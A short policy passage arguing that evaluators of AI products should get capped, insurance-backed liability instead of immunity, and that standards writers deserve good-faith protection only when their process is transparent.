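Capping evaluators' liability would be better than giving them immunity. A state could limit an evaluator's liability to the amount of a compulsory insurance policy, provided that the evaluator followed recognised methods, disclosed its conflicts of interest and acted on warning signs. An evaluator that was reckless or broke those conditions would lose the cap. The developer would remain fully liable, and a fund paid for by developers could compensate victims if the developer went bankrupt.

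Standards writers have a stronger case for a good-faith rule, because they often have to decide before the evidence is settled and don't see each product. But the protection should depend on how they work. A committee that publishes its evidence, answers objections and limits the votes of companies with a stake in the outcome deserves it more than a trade association that privately decides to delay.
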